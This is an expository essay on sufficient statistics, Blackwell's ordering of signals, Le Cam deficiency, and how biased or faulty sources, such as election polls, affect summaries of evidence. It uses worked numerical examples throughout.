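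φ′(x1, θ) / φ′(x2, θ) = −dx2/dx1.

The right-hand side does not involve θ because T does not, so the ratio of the slopes at any two points is the same in every state. This requires φ′(x, θ) = η(θ)t′(x) for some functions η and t. Integrating gives φ(x, θ) = η(θ)t(x) + c(θ), and taking exponentials gives an exponential family with one term. Cauchy readings fail this test because, with θ₀ = 0, the ratio of the slopes at x = 0 and x = 1 is 1 when θ = 1 but 0.4 when θ = 2.

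John Wentworth gives a similar argument for longer summaries in *The Additive Summary Equation*. The argument uses a grid with a row for each state, a column for each signal, and φ′(xᵢ, θ) in each cell. Small changes in the signals can affect the likelihood ratios only through the k numbers in T, so at most k columns are linearly independent. If k signals are fixed at values where their columns are independent, the column of any other signal is a linear combination of those k, whatever its value x, so φ′(x, θ) is a sum of k terms of the form η(θ)t′(x). This argument assumes that everything is differentiable. *Exponential families* (2003), an earlier set of MIT notes, contains a full proof under weaker assumptions.

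### Why the conditions matter

If n independent signals are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ, their likelihood is θ⁻ⁿ for every θ at or above the largest signal and zero below it. The largest signal is therefore sufficient, although the model is not an exponential family. The theorem does not apply because the range of possible signals depends on θ. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), the statistician Harold Jeffreys left the requirement of a fixed range out of the theorem in his book, even though an earlier section contained the uniform counterexample.

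Requiring the summary to be continuous rules out packing several signals into one number by alternating their digits. Dudley points out that two numbers can be combined this way, so that 0.27 and 0.51 become 0.2571. Repeating this would turn any list of signals into a single "sufficient" number without making the data any simpler.

The interval must also have no gaps. Dudley constructs an exponential family with two terms whose signals fall either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The sum of two signals is sufficient on its own, because it also determines how many of them are in the upper interval: none if the sum is below 2, one if it is between 2 and 4, and two if it is above 4.

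The theorem also has little force when there are few possible states. With two states, any model is an exponential family with one term, since

p(x | 1) = p(x | 0) · exp[log(p(x | 1)/p(x | 0))].

When there are two possible states and the signals are independent given the state, the total of the log-likelihood ratios is sufficient, even for Cauchy readings. This is why votes on a two-way question can always be combined by adding their weights. With m states, m − 1 such totals are enough.

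When θ can take any value, few error distributions allow a single number to summarize the signals without loss. Pfanzagl (1972), in *Transformation Groups and Sufficient Statistics*, studied models in which the state shifts or rescales the signals. Under regularity conditions, including that the summary is compatible with the shift or rescaling, essentially only the normal and gamma families have a continuous one-number summary. The gamma families include the waiting times in the table.

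### Signals of different kinds

The theorem assumes that all the signals follow the same distribution, which is not true of the shop's surveys or of exam questions of varying difficulty. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth drops this assumption but keeps conditional independence. If n signals have a sufficient summary of D numbers, then

p(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp[Σⱼ ηⱼ(θ) Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ)] · ∏ p(xᵢ | θ₀) · ∏ p(xₑ | θ)

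where j runs over at most D terms, i runs over the ordinary signals, e runs over at most D exceptions, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The ordinary signals may each have their own functions gᵢⱼ, but they must share the same functions ηⱼ of the state. The surveys fit this form with η(θ) = θ and gᵢ(xᵢ) = τᵢxᵢ, and no exceptions.

The exceptions can have any distribution, because a summary can include them in full. For example, with 99 normal readings and one Cauchy reading of the same quantity, the Cauchy reading and the precision-weighted total of the normal readings are together sufficient. The exceptions are the signals whose values we fixed in the grid argument, so that argument doesn't restrict their distributions. But if all the signals follow the same distribution and D is less than n, the exceptions share their distribution with at least one ordinary signal, so the limits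 on ordinary signals' distributions apply to them too.

The converse is slightly weaker. A model of this form has a sufficient summary made up of the totals and the exceptions, which may come to 2D numbers rather than D. The result also needs the same kind of conditions as the original theorem. Wentworth assumes smooth functions, and a reader of the post pointed out that the range of possible signals must not change with the state. Wentworth also extends the result to signals that influence each other, provided that each has direct links to only a few others.

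*Sufficient statistic paradox* (Cook, 2020) recounts a paradox that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw in the original theorem. Statistics is useful because it reduces large amounts of data to a few numbers, yet the theorem seems to allow this only if nature follows special laws that nobody really believes in. Diaconis suggested two ways out. The theorem concerns summaries of fixed length, so it doesn't apply to a summary that grows with the data. It also leaves open whether a short summary can keep nearly all of the information.

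Akdemir (2025), in *Likelihood-Preserving Embeddings for Statistical Inference*, trains neural networks to find approximate fixed-length summaries for models that have no exactly sufficient one. If the largest error that such a summary causes in the log-likelihood ratios shrinks to zero as signals accumulate, tests and estimates based on it agree with those from the full data in large samples. For Cauchy readings, the median alone keeps most of the information. *Generalized Estimators, Slope, Efficiency, and Fisher Information Bounds* (2022) expresses the median's loss of information as a reduction in sample size. That reduction is about 19 per cent in large samples, so the median of 100 Cauchy readings is roughly as accurate as the best estimate from 81.

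## How are summaries that lose something compared, and when is one good enough?

The plain average of the shop's two surveys and the analyst's verdict are not sufficient, so both lose something. Sufficiency does not rank summaries that lose something. The usual ranking is the Blackwell order, in which one signal ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as valuable in every decision problem. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), David Blackwell credited this definition to H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and S. Sherman, and looked for a way to check it without going through every decision problem.

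### Garbling

Let X be a signal with probabilities p(x | θ), and Y another signal with probabilities q(y | θ). Y is a garbling of X if there are probabilities m(y | x), which do not depend on the state, such that

q(y | θ) = Σₓ m(y | x) · p(x | θ)

for every outcome y and every state θ. Someone who holds X can then look at x, pick a y at random with the probabilities m(y | x), and end up with a signal that has the same distribution as Y in every state.

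QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, starts from a signal with three outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. If we replace each middle outcome with one of the outer two by tossing a coin, we get a two-outcome signal that is right 75 per cent of the time. We can't reverse this, because from even odds the three-outcome signal sometimes raises the probability of a state to 0.857, and no processing of the two-outcome signal can raise it above 0.75.

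Y can be a garbling of X even if nobody made Y from X. The error in the shop's first survey has variance 1, and the error in its second has variance 4. Adding independent normal noise of variance 3 to the first survey gives a signal with the same distribution as the second, so the second is a garbling of the first. A shop that can have only one of them should therefore always prefer the first. It would still gain from having both, because the surveys' errors are independent. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, distinguishes a signal that is more informative than another from one that makes the other redundant.

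The distinction disappears for summaries, because anyone who has the signals can compute the summary. Every summary T(X) is a garbling of X in which each m(t | x) is either 0 or 1. T is sufficient exactly when X is also a garbling of T, as when the clinic director recreates a lost record by shuffling cards.

### Blackwell's theorem

By Blackwell's theorem, X is at least as valuable as Y in every decision problem if and only if Y is a garbling of X.

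One direction follows from the argument with the director's shuffled cards. If Y is a garbling of X, someone who knows X can produce a substitute for Y that is just as useful as Y itself.

For the other direction, suppose that X is at least as valuable as Y in every decision problem, that there are finitely many states and outcomes, and that all states have the same prior probability. Börgers's proof uses a game between two players. An imitator, who holds X, picks a garbling rule m(y | x). An opponent picks a payoff u(y, θ) between 0 and 1 for every outcome y of Y and every state θ. The imitator's score is

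Σ_θ Σ_y [Σₓ m(y | x) p(x | θ) − q(y | θ)] · u(y, θ).

If each outcome of Y names an action, then the score is, up to a constant factor, the expected payoff of someone who follows the imitation minus that of someone who sees Y and takes the action it names.

Whatever payoffs the opponent picks, the imitator has a reply that scores at least 0, because taking the action given by Y is one way of using Y, and by assumption X allows an expected payoff at least as high. The score is linear in each player's choice, so by the minimax theorem of game theory, having such a reply to each payoff table implies that a single rule m* scores at least 0 against all of them.

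Suppose that under m* some outcome y were less probable in some state θ than under Y. The opponent could then set the payoff for that y and θ to 1 and every other payoff to 0, and the score would be negative. So no outcome is less probable in the imitation than in Y, in any state. Since the probabilities add up to one in both, no outcome can be more probable either. The imitation therefore matches Y exactly, so Y is a garbling of X.

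In 1951 Blackwell could prove this direction only for two states. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives a geometric proof, based on work by de Oliveira, that if Y is not a garbling of X, then Y is worth more than X in some decision problem. The probability tables produced by garbling X form a convex set. If Y's table lies outside that set, a flat surface separates the table from the set, and the coefficients of that surface are the payoffs of such a problem.

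### Comparing posteriors

Every decision problem has a curve like Ramsey's, which shows the best expected payoff at each belief and is convex, meaning it never bends downwards. A signal's value is the curve's average height at the signal's posteriors, minus its height at the prior. We can therefore restate Blackwell's theorem in terms of posteriors. X ranks at least as high as Y exactly when every convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average under X as under Y. This is true exactly when X's posteriors are a spread of Y's, which means we can get the distribution of X's posteriors by randomly moving each of Y's posteriors without changing its average position. The comparison comes out the same for any prior that gives every state a positive probability.

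People who only want accurate beliefs, and have no action to choose, should use the same ranking. A proper scoring rule grades a stated probability against the truth so that people expect their best score when they state what they believe. Pruss (2025) explains that one experiment is at least as good as another by every proper scoring rule exactly when it satisfies the condition on convex functions.

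Blackwell's test is easy to calculate for yes-or-no signals about two states. Starting from even odds, each signal gives one posterior after a "yes" and another after a "no". One signal ranks at least as high as another if the range between its two posteriors contains both of the other's.

Blackwell applied the test to sampling. Suppose 5 per cent of people carry a gene variant and 20 per cent have a certain disease. People with both make up 1 per cent of the population if the two are unrelated, and 2 per cent if they are linked. A researcher who wants to know whether the two are linked can examine people from any of four groups.

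| Group examined | Looking for | Chance if unrelated | Chance if linked | Probability of a link if found | Probability of a link if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | Disease | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.429 |
| Patients | Variant | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.667 | 0.486 |
| Healthy people | Variant | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.429 | 0.503 |
| Non-carriers | Disease | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.486 | 0.503 |

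The other groups' posteriors all lie between the carriers' posteriors, 0.429 and 0.667. Examining a carrier is therefore at least as valuable as examining anyone else, whatever decision depends on the link. Blackwell proves that the rarest of the four groups is always the best one to sample, and that this holds for samples of any size because adding more independent signals doesn't change the ranking. Patients and healthy people cannot be ranked against each other, since neither group's posteriors both lie between the other's.

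### Signals that cannot be ranked

Such pairs are common, so the Blackwell order is only a partial order. Suppose two states are equally likely. Signal A is always positive in state 1 and positive half the time in state 0. Signal B is positive half the time in state 1 and never in state 0. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel and Shikhman, 2019) uses this pair to show that either signal can be better than the other. The table gives the expected payoff of the best choice for two payoffs from acting, where not acting has a payoff of 0.

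| Payoff from acting | No signal | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in state 1, −1 in state 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 in state 1, −3 in state 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If acting has a payoff of 3 in state 1 and −1 in state 0, someone without a signal would act, so a signal is useful only if it can lead them not to act. A negative result from A proves that the state is 0. After a negative result from B, state 1 still has a probability of 1/3, and acting is still worthwhile. So A is worth 0.25 and B is worth nothing. If the payoffs are instead 1 and −3, someone without a signal would not act. A positive result from B proves that the state is 1, whereas one from A raises its probability only to 2/3, too low to justify acting. Now B is worth 0.25 and A is worth nothing.

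Neither signal is a garbling of the other. An imitation of B built from A must never be positive in state 0. Both outcomes of A occur in state 0, so the imitation would have to turn both into a negative. It would then never be positive in state 1 either, although B sometimes is. Imitating A from B fails in the same way.

Two summaries of the same signals can also be impossible to rank, because which one is better depends on the decision. Suppose two conditionally independent signals are each right 80 per cent of the time in either state, and the states are equally likely. Learning whether both signals were positive changes the probability of state 1 to 0.941 if they were and 0.273 if they were not. Learning whether at least one was positive changes it to 0.727 if so and 0.059 if not.

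With three or more states, a strong signal does not always rank above one that is almost pure noise. Blackwell considers a signal that is positive with probability 0, ½ and 1 in three states. In any garbling of this signal, the probability of a positive in the middle state is exactly halfway between the probabilities in the outer two. A faint signal that is positive with probability 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 is therefore not a garbling of it, because the halfway value is 0.505.

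Blackwell's theorem implies that the faint signal is worth more than the strong one in some decision, such as whether to take the following bet. The three states are equally likely, and the bet wins 1 in either outer state and loses 2 in the middle one. After a positive from the strong signal, the states have probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the bet has an expected payoff of zero. The payoff is also zero after a negative, so the strong signal is worth nothing in this decision. With the faint signal, the bet is very slightly favourable after a positive and very slightly unfavourable after a negative. Taking the bet only after a positive makes the faint signal worth about 0.003.

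### Why mutual information does not settle the ranking

One way to rank all signals is by the amount of information they carry. The usual measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of the state, −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), measures uncertainty in bits, and is 1 bit when there are two equally likely states. The mutual information between a signal and the state is how much learning the signal reduces this entropy on average.

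Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, shows that mutual information is the value of information in one particular decision problem, where the action is to assign a probability to each state and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one. A signal that ranks higher in the Blackwell order must therefore have at least as much mutual information. But a signal with more mutual information need not rank higher, because it may be less valuable in other decision problems. QuantEcon makes the same point in terms of uncertainty. Entropy is one concave measure of uncertainty, and the Blackwell order requires the expected fall to be at least as large in every such measure.

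*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how much the two rankings can differ. The state is 0, 1 or 2, with prior probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. Signals C and D each take the value 0 or 1.

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that C shows 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.31 bits |
| Chance that D shows 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.66 bits |

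A decision maker must bet on state 1 or state 2, and wins 1 if the bet is right. With no signal, the best bet is state 1, which wins with probability 3/8. With C, the best rule is to bet on state 1 if C shows 0 and on state 2 if it shows 1, which wins with probability 1/2. With D, state 1 is still the best bet if D shows 0, and ties with state 2 if D shows 1. So D doesn't improve the bet, though it has more than twice as much mutual information as C. Much of D's information is about state 0, where neither bet wins. D is worse than C at telling state 1 from state 2 because it usually shows 1 in both.

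C depends only on whether the state is 2. D has exactly the same statistical relation to whether the state is 2, and can also help to tell state 0 from state 1. Rauh and colleagues find it paradoxical that C can still be better. They explain that when a signal is imperfect, how it mixes up the states matters as well as how much it reveals about each question.

A signal can have more mutual information with the state under every prior and still be worse for some decisions. Rauh and colleagues note that such cases were already known. For example, two sources might report on a state with two possible values. The first reveals the state 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gives no answer. The second always answers and is right 90 per cent of the time. At even odds the first source carries 0.60 bits and the second 0.53, and the first also carries more at all other odds. But someone who has to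 guess the state at even odds is right 80 per cent of the time with the first source and 90 per cent with the second.

### When the decision is known

The Blackwell order compares summaries across every decision problem, but a person using a summary often faces only one. Suppose again that there are two 80 per cent signals and the states are equally likely, and that someone learns only whether both signals were positive.

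| Signals | How often | Probability of state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.34 | 0.941 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.500 |
| Both negative | 0.34 | 0.059 |
| "Not both positive" | 0.66 | 0.273 |

For guessing the state, the summary is as good as both signals. With both signals, a person guesses 1 after two positives and 0 after two negatives, and has an even chance of being right when the signals disagree. With the summary, a person guesses 1 after a "yes" and 0 after a "no". Either way, the guess is right 80 per cent of the time.

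Now suppose that acting gains 7 in state 1 and loses 3 in state 0, and that not acting gains 0. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of state 1 is above 3/(7 + 3), or 0.3. A person with both signals acts unless both are negative, and has an expected gain of 2.82. For a person with only the summary, the probability after a "no" is 0.273, so they do not act, even though acting would be right when the signals disagree. Their expected gain is 2.18. Since someone with no signals would act and expect to gain 2, the pair is worth 0.82 and the summary 0.18.

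Good's proof shows that a summary is as valuable as the signals in a given decision problem exactly when, for each value of the summary, some single action is best for all the signals behind that value. For example, "not both positive" combines signals that give posteriors of 0.5 and 0.059. This loses nothing if the threshold for acting is at least 0.5 or at most 0.059, but it loses something in between. For a given total of gain and loss, it loses most when the threshold is 0.273, the posterior after a "no", because the person is then indifferent between acting and not acting.

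The shortest summary that meets this condition is a recommended action, like the analyst's verdict to the shop. It is enough for only one payoff table and one prior. A change of prior can do as much damage as the change of payoffs we saw earlier. Suppose the task is again to guess the state, but state 1 now has a prior probability of 0.8. Someone with both signals should guess 1 unless both are negative, and is right 89.6 per cent of the time. The summary was as good as both signals under an even prior, but it doesn't help here. State 1 is the better guess even after a "no", so someone with only the summary always guesses 1 and is right 80 per cent of the time, just as they would be without any signals.

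If there are two states and each client of an adviser chooses whether or not to act, a client's choice depends on which side of a threshold the adviser's posterior falls. The client's payoffs and prior determine that threshold. An adviser serving three clients with different thresholds needs four grades, one for each interval the thresholds create. Reporting the full posterior works for any number of clients.

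When a summary is used for several separate decisions whose payoffs add up, its total loss is the sum of its losses in each. This follows from how values of information add, which *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) examines in detail. Every signal is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate, parallel decision. Adding options to a single choice does not always make information more valuable. When the shop could also stock a rival product that earned 0.5 for certain, the value of its two surveys fell from 0.297 to 0.112.

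### Ranking signals for some decisions only

The Blackwell order leaves many signals unranked because it ranks one signal above another only if the first is at least as useful in every decision problem, however odd. Suppose two gauges measure θ with a uniformly distributed error, which lies within 0.5 of zero for the fine gauge and within 0.75 for the coarse one. The Blackwell order does not rank these gauges, even though the fine one seems obviously better.

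But suppose that θ is equally likely to be any of a long run of multiples of 0.5, and we must guess whether it is a whole number. Except at the ends of the run, a reading from the fine gauge is compatible with two neighbouring values of θ, one whole and the other not, so it doesn't help us guess. A reading from the coarse gauge is compatible with three neighbouring values, all equally probable. Either two of the three are whole or two are not, so we can guess right two times out of three. The fine gauge therefore does not rank above the coarse one.

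Few people face such a decision. In 1988 Erich Lehmann, who co-wrote the 1950 paper on minimal sufficient summaries, proposed a ranking for more ordinary cases. It applies to signals with a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that a higher reading always makes higher states relatively more likely. It suits decisions where higher states call for higher actions, such as how much of a product to stock. Lehmann's method ranks the fine gauge higher.

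*Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) extends this approach to signals without a monotone likelihood ratio and defines two rankings, both weaker than Blackwell's.

- In the posterior-mean order, X ranks at least as high as Y if, for every prior, the posterior mean of the state is at least as spread out under X as under Y. This is true exactly when X is at least as valuable in every choice between two actions in which the advantage of one over the other changes sign at most once as the state rises.
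- In the linear-Blackwell order, X must be at least as valuable in every choice between two actions, whatever the pattern of payoffs.

The posterior-mean order covers decisions in which the advantage of one action over another changes sign only once as θ rises. The shop's choice is one of these, because the advantage of stocking the new product over a rival with a certain profit rises with θ. The bet in which the faint signal beat the strong one falls outside this class, because it wins in both outer states and loses in the middle one. The strong signal is at least as valuable as the faint one for every decision in the class, so the posterior-mean order ranks the two signals, while the linear-Blackwell order does not.

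Chen proves that the posterior-mean order agrees with Lehmann's ranking when both signals have a monotone likelihood ratio, and that all of these rankings agree with Blackwell's when there are only two states. The posterior-mean order does not depend on the numbers assigned to the states, as long as the states stay in the same sequence from lowest to highest.

The results also extend to some decisions with more than two actions. They hold whenever the actions can be ordered so that, for any belief, the expected payoff rises up to the best action and falls after it. A shop choosing how many units to stock often faces such a decision, since profit rises with the quantity up to some point and then falls.

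### Measuring the loss

The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure called deficiency, which shows how much a summary loses rather than only how it ranks. It is based on how closely a garbling rule can imitate the full signals using only the summary. In each state, the rule's error is the largest difference, over all sets of outcomes, between a set's probability under the imitation and under the real signals. The deficiency δ is the smallest average error that any garbling rule can achieve, with states weighted by the prior. If every state has a positive prior probability, δ is zero exactly when the summary is sufficient.

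Le Cam's randomisation theorem, which van Rooyen proves for finite signals, connects δ to decisions. Suppose that in every state the best and worst actions differ in payoff by at most R. Then

V(X) − V(T) ≤ δ · R

and no smaller bound holds for all such decision problems. The inequality follows from imitation. Someone who has only T can make up a substitute for X and act on it as if it were real. In each state, the expected payoff then falls by at most R times the difference between the two distributions.

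For the summary "Were both positive?", with equal priors, the best imitation turns a "yes" into two positives. It turns a "no" into one positive and one negative with probability 1/3, and into two negatives with probability 2/3. This matches the true probabilities in state 0. In state 1 it produces two negatives 24 per cent of the time instead of 4 per cent, a difference of 0.2. The average over the two states gives δ = 0.1.

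When acting yields 7 or −3, R is 7, so the summary can lose at most 0.7, and it loses 0.64. When acting yields 8 or −3, the summary loses 0.8, which equals the bound. Van Rooyen shows that linear programming can find deficiencies, so there is no need to guess the best imitation.

A small deficiency is reassuring only if the stakes are limited. If a report leaves out an alarm that sounds once in 10,000 cases, its deficiency is at most 0.0001. But if a wrong choice can cost £1 million, the omission can cost up to £100 per case on average. The shop's profit θ could be any number, so R has no limit and the theorem gives no bound.

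One can instead ask what fraction of signal Y's value signal X is sure to have in every decision problem. *Weighted Garbling* (Kim and Obara, 2026) studies the largest such fraction. For signals with finitely many outcomes, it is positive exactly when all of Y's posteriors lie within the range that X's posteriors span. Starting from even odds, the silent source has posteriors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the talkative one has 0.1 and 0.9, so the silent source is guaranteed a positive fraction of the talkative one's value. That fraction is 75 per cent. The worst case is guessing at even odds, where the silent source is worth 0.3 and the talkative one 0.4. The talkative source has no guaranteed fraction of the silent one's value, because it is worth nothing to someone who needs to be 95 per cent sure before acting.

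Summaries that hide the strongest evidence score poorly on this measure. Reporting only the majority colour of three draws from the urn guarantees no positive fraction of the draws' value, because three greens raise the probability of state 1 more than "mostly green" does.

Statisticians often measure the loss as a reduction in sample size, as with the median of Cauchy readings. For normal errors the average is sufficient, so the median is a garbling of it and cannot be more valuable in any decision. The fraction of n readings that falls below the true value varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). In large samples, dividing this by the density f of the errors at zero gives the standard error of the median, so the median's variance is 1/(4nf²). For normal errors of variance v, f² is 1/(2πv), so the median has variance πv/(2n), while the average has variance v/n. The median's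 efficiency is the average's variance divided by its own, which is 2/π or about 0.64, so the median of 100 readings is about as precise as the average of 64.

The percentage of value lost usually differs from the percentage of answers wasted. Suppose the shop, which is initially indifferent, asks 100 customers about its product, and each answer is θ plus an independent normal error of variance 100. The average of the answers has an error variance of 1 and is worth 0.282. The median is worth 0.249, which is 12 per cent less. If the alternative is a rival product with a certain profit of 0.5, the average is worth 0.100 and the median 0.075, a loss of 25 per cent. With 10,000 customers and no rival, the average is worth 0.397 and the median 0.396. Using the median still wastes the equivalent of about 3,600 customers' answers, but by then the shop knows θ so well that those answers would hardly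 ever change its choice.

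## What goes wrong when some of the signals are biased?

The weights that make an average sufficient depend on the size of each source's random error, assuming each source is right on average. But many sources have a bias, a systematic error that does not shrink when someone consults the source again. For example, if a bathroom scale reads two kilos too high every morning, stepping on it ten times will not correct the reading.

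### A bias of known size

A known bias does no harm. If the shop knows that its second survey overstates the product's profit by 0.5, it can subtract 0.5 from that survey's result. It can also correct for the bias if it has only the weighted average, (4x1 + x2)/5. The second survey counts for one fifth of that average, so its bias raises the average by 0.1, and the shop subtracts 0.1.

The number of approvals can also be a sufficient summary of the votes when referees have known biases. Suppose an even-handed referee approves 75 per cent of sound papers and 25 per cent of unsound ones, which are odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. A lenient referee, whose odds of approving either kind of paper are three times as high, approves 90 and 50 per cent. A strict referee, whose odds are a third as high, approves 50 and 10 per cent. These biases work like the difficulties of exam questions in the Rasch model,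 so the number of approvals is sufficient for any panel drawn from the three types. An editor must know the referees' biases to interpret the number, but doesn't need to know who voted which way.

### A bias of unknown size

Now suppose the shop does not know the second survey's bias and treats it as normal with mean 0 and variance 4, independent of the random errors and of θ. The variance of the bias adds to that of the random error, so the second survey's total error has variance 8 and its precision falls from ¼ to ⅛. The two surveys together are worth 0.290 instead of 0.297. The average (8x1 + x2)/9, which gives the first survey eight times the weight of the second, is also worth 0.290 because it is sufficient.

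An analyst who does not know about the bias would keep using the old weights of 4 to 1. The resulting weighted average is worth 0.285, compared with 0.282 for the first survey alone and 0.221 for the plain average. The table shows what happens as the possible bias grows.

| Standard deviation of the second survey's bias | Both surveys | Average with weights 4 to 1 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
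| 0 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.266 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| 4 | 0.286 | 0.255 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.283 | 0.166 | 0.076 |
| Grows without limit | 0.282 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who has both results can ignore the second, so the pair is never worth less than the first survey alone, which is worth 0.282. With only an average, there is no way to remove the second survey's effect. Once the variance of the bias exceeds 5, the average with the old weights is worth less than the first survey alone, and as the variance grows further, both fixed averages eventually become worthless.

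Interviewing more people does not solve the problem. If a survey's random error has variance v and its bias has variance B, then n surveys by the same agency have an average whose error variance is

B + v/n

and its precision never exceeds 1/B. With B = 4, even an unlimited number of interviews would be worth only as much as the original second survey, which had no bias and a random error of variance 4. The shop would do better to look for a signal that measures the bias itself.

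### Sources that are sometimes faulty

We knew in advance that the second survey was suspect, but often nobody knows which source is faulty. Suppose four sources report on θ, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty. Errors are normal, with standard deviation 1 for a sound source and 10 for a faulty one. Suppose also that the prior is so spread out that it hardly affects the estimate.

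| The four reports | Average | Best estimate of θ | Chance that θ is within 1 of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2.5 | 0.03 | under 1% |
| 5, 5, 5, −5 | 2.5 | 4.97 | under 1% |
| 0, 0, 5, 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12% |

Four sound sources would almost never disagree as much as those in the second row. Either the fourth source is faulty or the other three all are, and one fault is far more likely than three. The best estimate therefore gives the 10 almost no weight. Averaging the signals discards the disagreement, which is evidence about which source to trust.

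Adding a measure of spread to the average does not solve the problem. The second and third rows have the same average and the same standard deviation, but their best estimates of θ are almost 5 apart. The median does better, since it is 0 in the second row and 5 in the third. But it is 2.5 in both the first row and the last, even though in the last row two of the sources are probably faulty and θ is probably near 0 or near 5. Someone deciding whether to bet that θ is close to 2.5 needs to tell those rows apart.

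The mixture of two normal errors is not an exponential family, so by the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem no summary of fixed length stays sufficient as the number of reports grows. The sorted list of reports is always sufficient, because the reports are exchangeable.

### A bias that every source shares

If all the sources have the same bias, the average is sufficient again. Let xᵢ = θ + β + eᵢ, where β is the shared bias and the eᵢ are independent normal errors of equal variance. Given β, the signals are unbiased readings of θ + β, and their joint density has the form g(T(x), θ + β) · h(x), where T is the average. Averaging over the possible values of β changes only g, so the factorisation theorem still applies.

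The average loses nothing here, but the signals themselves are poor. Suppose the shop commissions surveys that each have a random error of variance 1, and that they share a bias of variance 1. One such survey is worth 0.230, ten are worth 0.275 and an unlimited number are worth 0.282, as much as a single unbiased survey. Reading the results one by one does not help, because a shared bias moves them all by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Close agreement among the surveys is therefore no evidence that the bias is small. (Random errors that only some of the signals share need a different treatment, which comes later.)

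The risk is overestimating the average's precision. Someone who assumed that the errors in 100 of these surveys were independent would give the average a standard error of 0.1, but the true figure is 1.005.

### Election polls

Election polls are useful for studying shared bias because the count later reveals the true result. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level races in the United States between 1998 and 2014. The typical error (the root mean square) in the Republican's share of the two-party vote was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most of the published margins of error implied. For Senate races, 95 per cent intervals based on sample size alone contained the true result only 73 per cent of the time.

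Shirani-Mehr and colleagues tested whether these errors were just large random errors, which an average would reduce. They simulated unbiased polls with twice the variance that random sampling predicts, and the averages of the real polls were still more scattered around the election results than the averages of the simulated ones. They then fitted a model that gives each race its own bias, shared by all of its polls, and its own extra variance. The average size of the bias was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, warn that typical models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues let the bias change over time, and report similar results when they hold it constant.

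If the biases in Senate races are roughly normal, an average size of 2.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6. The average of ten polls of 800 people each has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, but a total error of about 2.7 once the bias is included. With a hundred such polls, the total error is still about 2.6.

A reader cannot subtract this bias because its direction varies, and the errors were centred near zero over all the races in the data. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls of the same race err in the same direction because pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people and use similar methods to guess who will vote and to correct for people who don't answer. They also point out that a constant bias cancels when someone uses polls to track changes in a candidate's support. Polls can therefore be a good guide to whether a candidate is gaining, even when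 they are a poor guide to who is ahead.

Between 2016 and 2024, the bias looked as if it might be known after all. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), polls in the last two weeks of the campaigns overstated the Democrats' lead by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. (An error in the lead is about twice as large as the same error in one party's share.) Many pollsters tried to correct for this by weighting their samples by party or past vote. Nearly 70 per cent of national polls did so in 2024, according to a Pew analysis cited in Neal Rothschild's *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026).

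In the midterm elections of November 2026, the polls erred in the other direction. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average. The usual miss since 1998 has been about 2.8 points in either direction. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, compares three published averages with the results of 27 Senate and governor races and also finds that the polls generally underestimated the Democrats. Someone who had treated the 2024 error as a known bias and subtracted 2.7 points from the Democrats' lead would have missed by about 6 points instead of 3.5.

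Some of the polling bias in 2026 was specific to individual pollsters. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, examined the final polls of five organisations in six close Senate races. Their average errors ranged from 2.10 to 7.15 points, though not all of them had polled every race. Yet every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. In the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey, the polling average gave the Democrat a lead of 3.3 points, and she won by about 13. According to RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday*, no poll taken that October had shown so large a lead, so no weighted average of those signals could have matched the result.

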